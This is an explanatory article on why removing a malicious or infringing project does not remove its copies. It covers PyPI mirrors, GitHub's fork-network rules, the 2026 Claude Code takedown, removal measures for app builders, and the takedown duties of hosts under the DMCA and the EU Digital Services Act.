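Removing a package from the registry also doesn't delete every copy. Guo and colleagues found 1,791 known malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors. More than 72 per cent remained there long after they were discovered, and on the mirror run by Tsinghua University in China the figure was 89 per cent. A developer who installs through such a mirror can still get malware that PyPI has deleted. These figures date from 2023, and the mirrors may have improved since.

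A removed package can survive on a mirror without anyone deliberately keeping it, because mirrors copy new packages but don't always copy deletions. Researchers use these copies to study deleted malware, so a mirror could block installations of a removed package but still give researchers the files on request.

PyPI administrators can quarantine a suspicious project, which stops people from installing it and its owner from changing it while staff investigate. They can then delete the project or lift the quarantine. Quarantine protects only people who install from PyPI itself, unless mirrors block the project too.

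### What happens to forks on GitHub

On GitHub, whether a fork stays up after its parent is removed depends on who removed the parent and why. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* gives the rules for removals by owners in the edition that companies run on their own servers. The public site seems to work the same way, since forks of ARTEX stayed up after its developer withdrew it. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sets separate rules for complaints under the DMCA, the US law under which copyright holders ask websites to remove material.

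| What happens to the parent | What happens to its forks |
|---|---|
| Owner deletes a public repository | They stay up, and the oldest active public fork becomes the new parent |
| Owner makes a public repository private | They stay public, in a separate network |
| Owner deletes a private repository | Its private forks go too |
| GitHub disables it after a notice that names only the parent | They stay up |
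| GitHub disables it after a notice that covers the whole network | They all go |

When an owner deletes a public repository, GitHub puts the oldest surviving fork at the top of the fork network. An investigator who looks at it later may mistake that fork's owner for the original author, so anyone planning to remove a malicious project should first save the record of its forks.

Until October 2014, GitHub automatically disabled every fork when it disabled the parent repository, according to its *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). It stopped because a fork can differ a great deal from its parent. Copyright holders now have to investigate the forks and name each one that infringes, and GitHub splits up the fork network so that the others stay online.

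Networks of more than 100 repositories are an exception because they are hard to check one by one. If the copyright holder states that, based on a representative number of forks, all or most of them infringe to the same extent as the parent, GitHub may disable the whole network.

A single takedown notice can remove more projects than hundreds of others combined. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* reported 18,472 projects taken down in the first half of 2024, up from 6,358 in the previous six months, although the number of notices rose only from 964 to 1,041. GitHub attributed the jump largely to a single takedown. If the other notices removed as many projects on average as before, that one removed more than 11,000.

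None of this applies to malware, because GitHub accepts only copyright complaints through this procedure. A separate GitHub policy covers malware, and it isn't meant to remove every copy from the site.

### The Claude Code takedown

The best-documented use of the network rule involved leaked source code, not fraud. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming agent, with a file in the npm package that led to the program's private source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that people copied the code across GitHub within hours. Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data.

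Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice claiming that the entire main copy infringed and that most of its forks did so to the same extent. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes these as separate notices, but 8,100 is the number of repositories. GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in all of 2025.

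Developers soon complained that they had lost forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which contained none of the leaked code. A developer known as Theo had only edited a skill in his fork, and another fork held skills, examples and documentation. The developers probably had no chance to object beforehand, because GitHub doesn't give owners time to make changes when a notice claims that an entire repository infringes.

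Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not meant to send notices to legitimate forks and was working with GitHub to fix the problem. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest.

Anthropic ended up pursuing 97 of about 8,100 repositories, or 1.2 per cent. Some of the others may also have contained leaked code, since the narrower request covered only those Anthropic chose to pursue. The most likely explanation for the mistake is that the leaked copy belonged to the same network as the public repository, so a statement about "most of the forks" would have covered thousands of people who had forked the public version for ordinary reasons.

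The takedown made direct copies of the leak harder to find, but it didn't remove a version called Claw-Code. The developer Sigrid Jin made that version overnight by having OpenAI's Codex rewrite the program's core in another programming language. Jenkins reports that it gathered about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there at the end of April. Whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright is untested.

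A fraudster could rebuild a fake payment page in the same way, and removing every fork of the original wouldn't reach the new one.

### How far each kind of removal reaches

Suppose the fake library page has 20 forks, all still fraudulent. The builder has a record of 15 of them, and the other five are copies that people downloaded and uploaded again as new projects. Counting the original, there are 21 harmful projects.

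| What the builder removes | Projects removed | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 of 21 | 20 |
| The original and every fork on record | 16 of 21 | 5 |
| Also 4 of the other 5, found by a search for similar projects | 20 of 21 | 1 |

The biggest gain, from 1 to 16, requires only checking the builder's records. The last four take more work to find, because a search for similar projects also turns up innocent ones that someone has to review. The one project left up matters more than its share suggests, because the family can grow back if strangers can find and fork it.

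Now suppose that the original is the honest bakery's order form, and fraudsters have turned three of its 200 forks into scams. Deleting the original and all its forks would remove 198 honest projects along with the three scams, or 66 honest projects for each scam. The Claude Code takedown disabled more than 80 other repositories for each one that Anthropic went on to pursue.

Checking the bakery project and its copies is much better than deleting them all. If a scanner caught all three frauds and wrongly flagged one honest project in 50, staff would need to review about seven projects.

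Being a fork of the library page is strong evidence that a project is harmful, but a fork of the bakery form is harmful only if its owner made it so. If the builder's saved copy from the moment of forking already contains the harmful part, the builder should take the fork offline immediately. Otherwise, it should judge the fork by its current behavior.

Harmful code inherited from the original doesn't always justify deleting a copy. The teacher's copy of the rigged quiz app must stop sending out pupils' names, but it may also hold a term's worth of results. The builder should pause the app and explain the problem, then let the teacher remove the harmful code.

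### What builders could do about copies

The easiest improvement is to block new forks of a project as soon as someone credibly reports it. If the review takes two days and strangers fork the project from its library page three times a day, a freeze prevents six more copies. The freeze does little harm to an honest owner, because visitors can still use the app while staff decide. The platform can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need for a removal. Someone could send false reports to stop a rival's template from spreading, but the freeze would end with the review.

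When the builder removes a project, it should immediately scan all of the project's descendants, including unpublished ones. Lovable's daily scan covers only published projects. A fork that its owner is still preparing hasn't harmed anyone yet and is the easiest to stop.

Closing an account removes more when the operator has put many projects in it. Antiy traced 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to just 12 accounts, so closing each one would have removed about 100 skills on average. In the campaign that JFrog found, almost every GitHub repository had its own account, so closing an account usually achieved no more than deleting the repository. That campaign also seems to have used hijacked Hugging Face accounts, which need to be returned to their owners.

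Automatic bans can also punish people for ordinary copying. GitHub rejects "three strikes" rules because developers routinely fork popular projects, any of which might later attract a copyright notice. It reviews each case before blocking an account. Under a strikes rule, the people who lost forks in the Claude Code takedown would have received a strike for copying a repository that Anthropic had made public.

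Hosts already share some information about phishing. The APWG's exchange collects reports from security companies, banks and internet providers, and distributes the addresses of fake pages and the brands they imitate. An address is enough to block a page, but another builder would need a fingerprint of the code or the page's appearance to recognise the same project uploaded under a new name. Outsiders can partly fill this gap. JFrog followed one campaign from Hugging Face to GitHub, and both hosts disabled their part of it.

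All these measures will sometimes affect the wrong person. GitHub lets users appeal a moderation decision for up to six months. People decide the appeals, and if the original reviewer wants to uphold the decision, a colleague must review it independently.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Block new forks during a review | No app builder seems to have announced it; PyPI's quarantine is the closest equivalent |
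| Scan descendants after a removal | Partly in use, since Lovable scans published projects daily; there is no public account of a scan that follows lineage |
| Act on accounts | In use on GitHub; Lovable told Proofpoint that it planned account checks for autumn 2025 |
| Share matches between hosts | In use for addresses through the APWG; apparently not for the code of projects |
| Allow appeals | In use on Lovable and GitHub |

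### What the law requires of hosts

US copyright law gives hosts a reason to remove too much. A host that follows the DMCA's procedure is protected from copyright liability for what its users post, so it has little to gain by questioning a notice. GitHub says it checks that a notice meets the legal requirements and leaves the two sides to argue the merits. A user who objects can send a counter notice, and GitHub restores the material unless the copyright holder goes to court within 10 to 14 days.

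That pressure may have eased. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that Cox, an internet provider, wasn't liable for copyright infringement merely because it served customers who might infringe. GitHub had supported that outcome and welcomed the ruling. The effect on GitHub or an app builder is less clear, though, because they host files rather than provide a connection.

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers illegal content in general, including fraud. It has applied to most online services since February 2024, and it covers companies outside the EU that serve people inside it.

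Under the act, every host must give people an easy way to report illegal content electronically. A report should explain what is illegal and give the exact address. The host must decide promptly and fairly, then tell the person who reported it what it decided. The act sets no fixed deadline, but a host that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly can become liable for it. A report that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge.

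The host must also give the owner specific reasons for a removal, say whether software made the decision, and explain how to challenge it. An exception for deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes might cover a flood of fake shops, but it wouldn't cover honest bakers. A builder that deleted the bakery's whole family would owe reasons to the owners of 198 honest projects, and sharing an ancestor with a fraud would be a hard reason to defend.

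The act requires online platforms to warn users who frequently post obviously illegal content, then suspend them for a reasonable period. Platforms must also warn people who keep sending obviously unfounded reports, then ignore their reports for a reasonable period. This rule exempts small companies and covers only services that spread users' content to the public. A builder with a public gallery fits that description better than one that only hosts websites. A fraudster who opens a new account for every page may never count as a repeat offender.

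Users of larger platforms can also complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. GitHub mentions this option for users in the EU.

The act doesn't require hosts to monitor everything they store or to look for forks of a project they have removed. A bank can report the address of a fake page, but not that of a private fork that nobody has published yet.

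In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of content the court has found illegal and, in some circumstances, close equivalents. Without such an order, a bank that wants the forks removed has to report each one as it appears, or persuade the builder to look for them.
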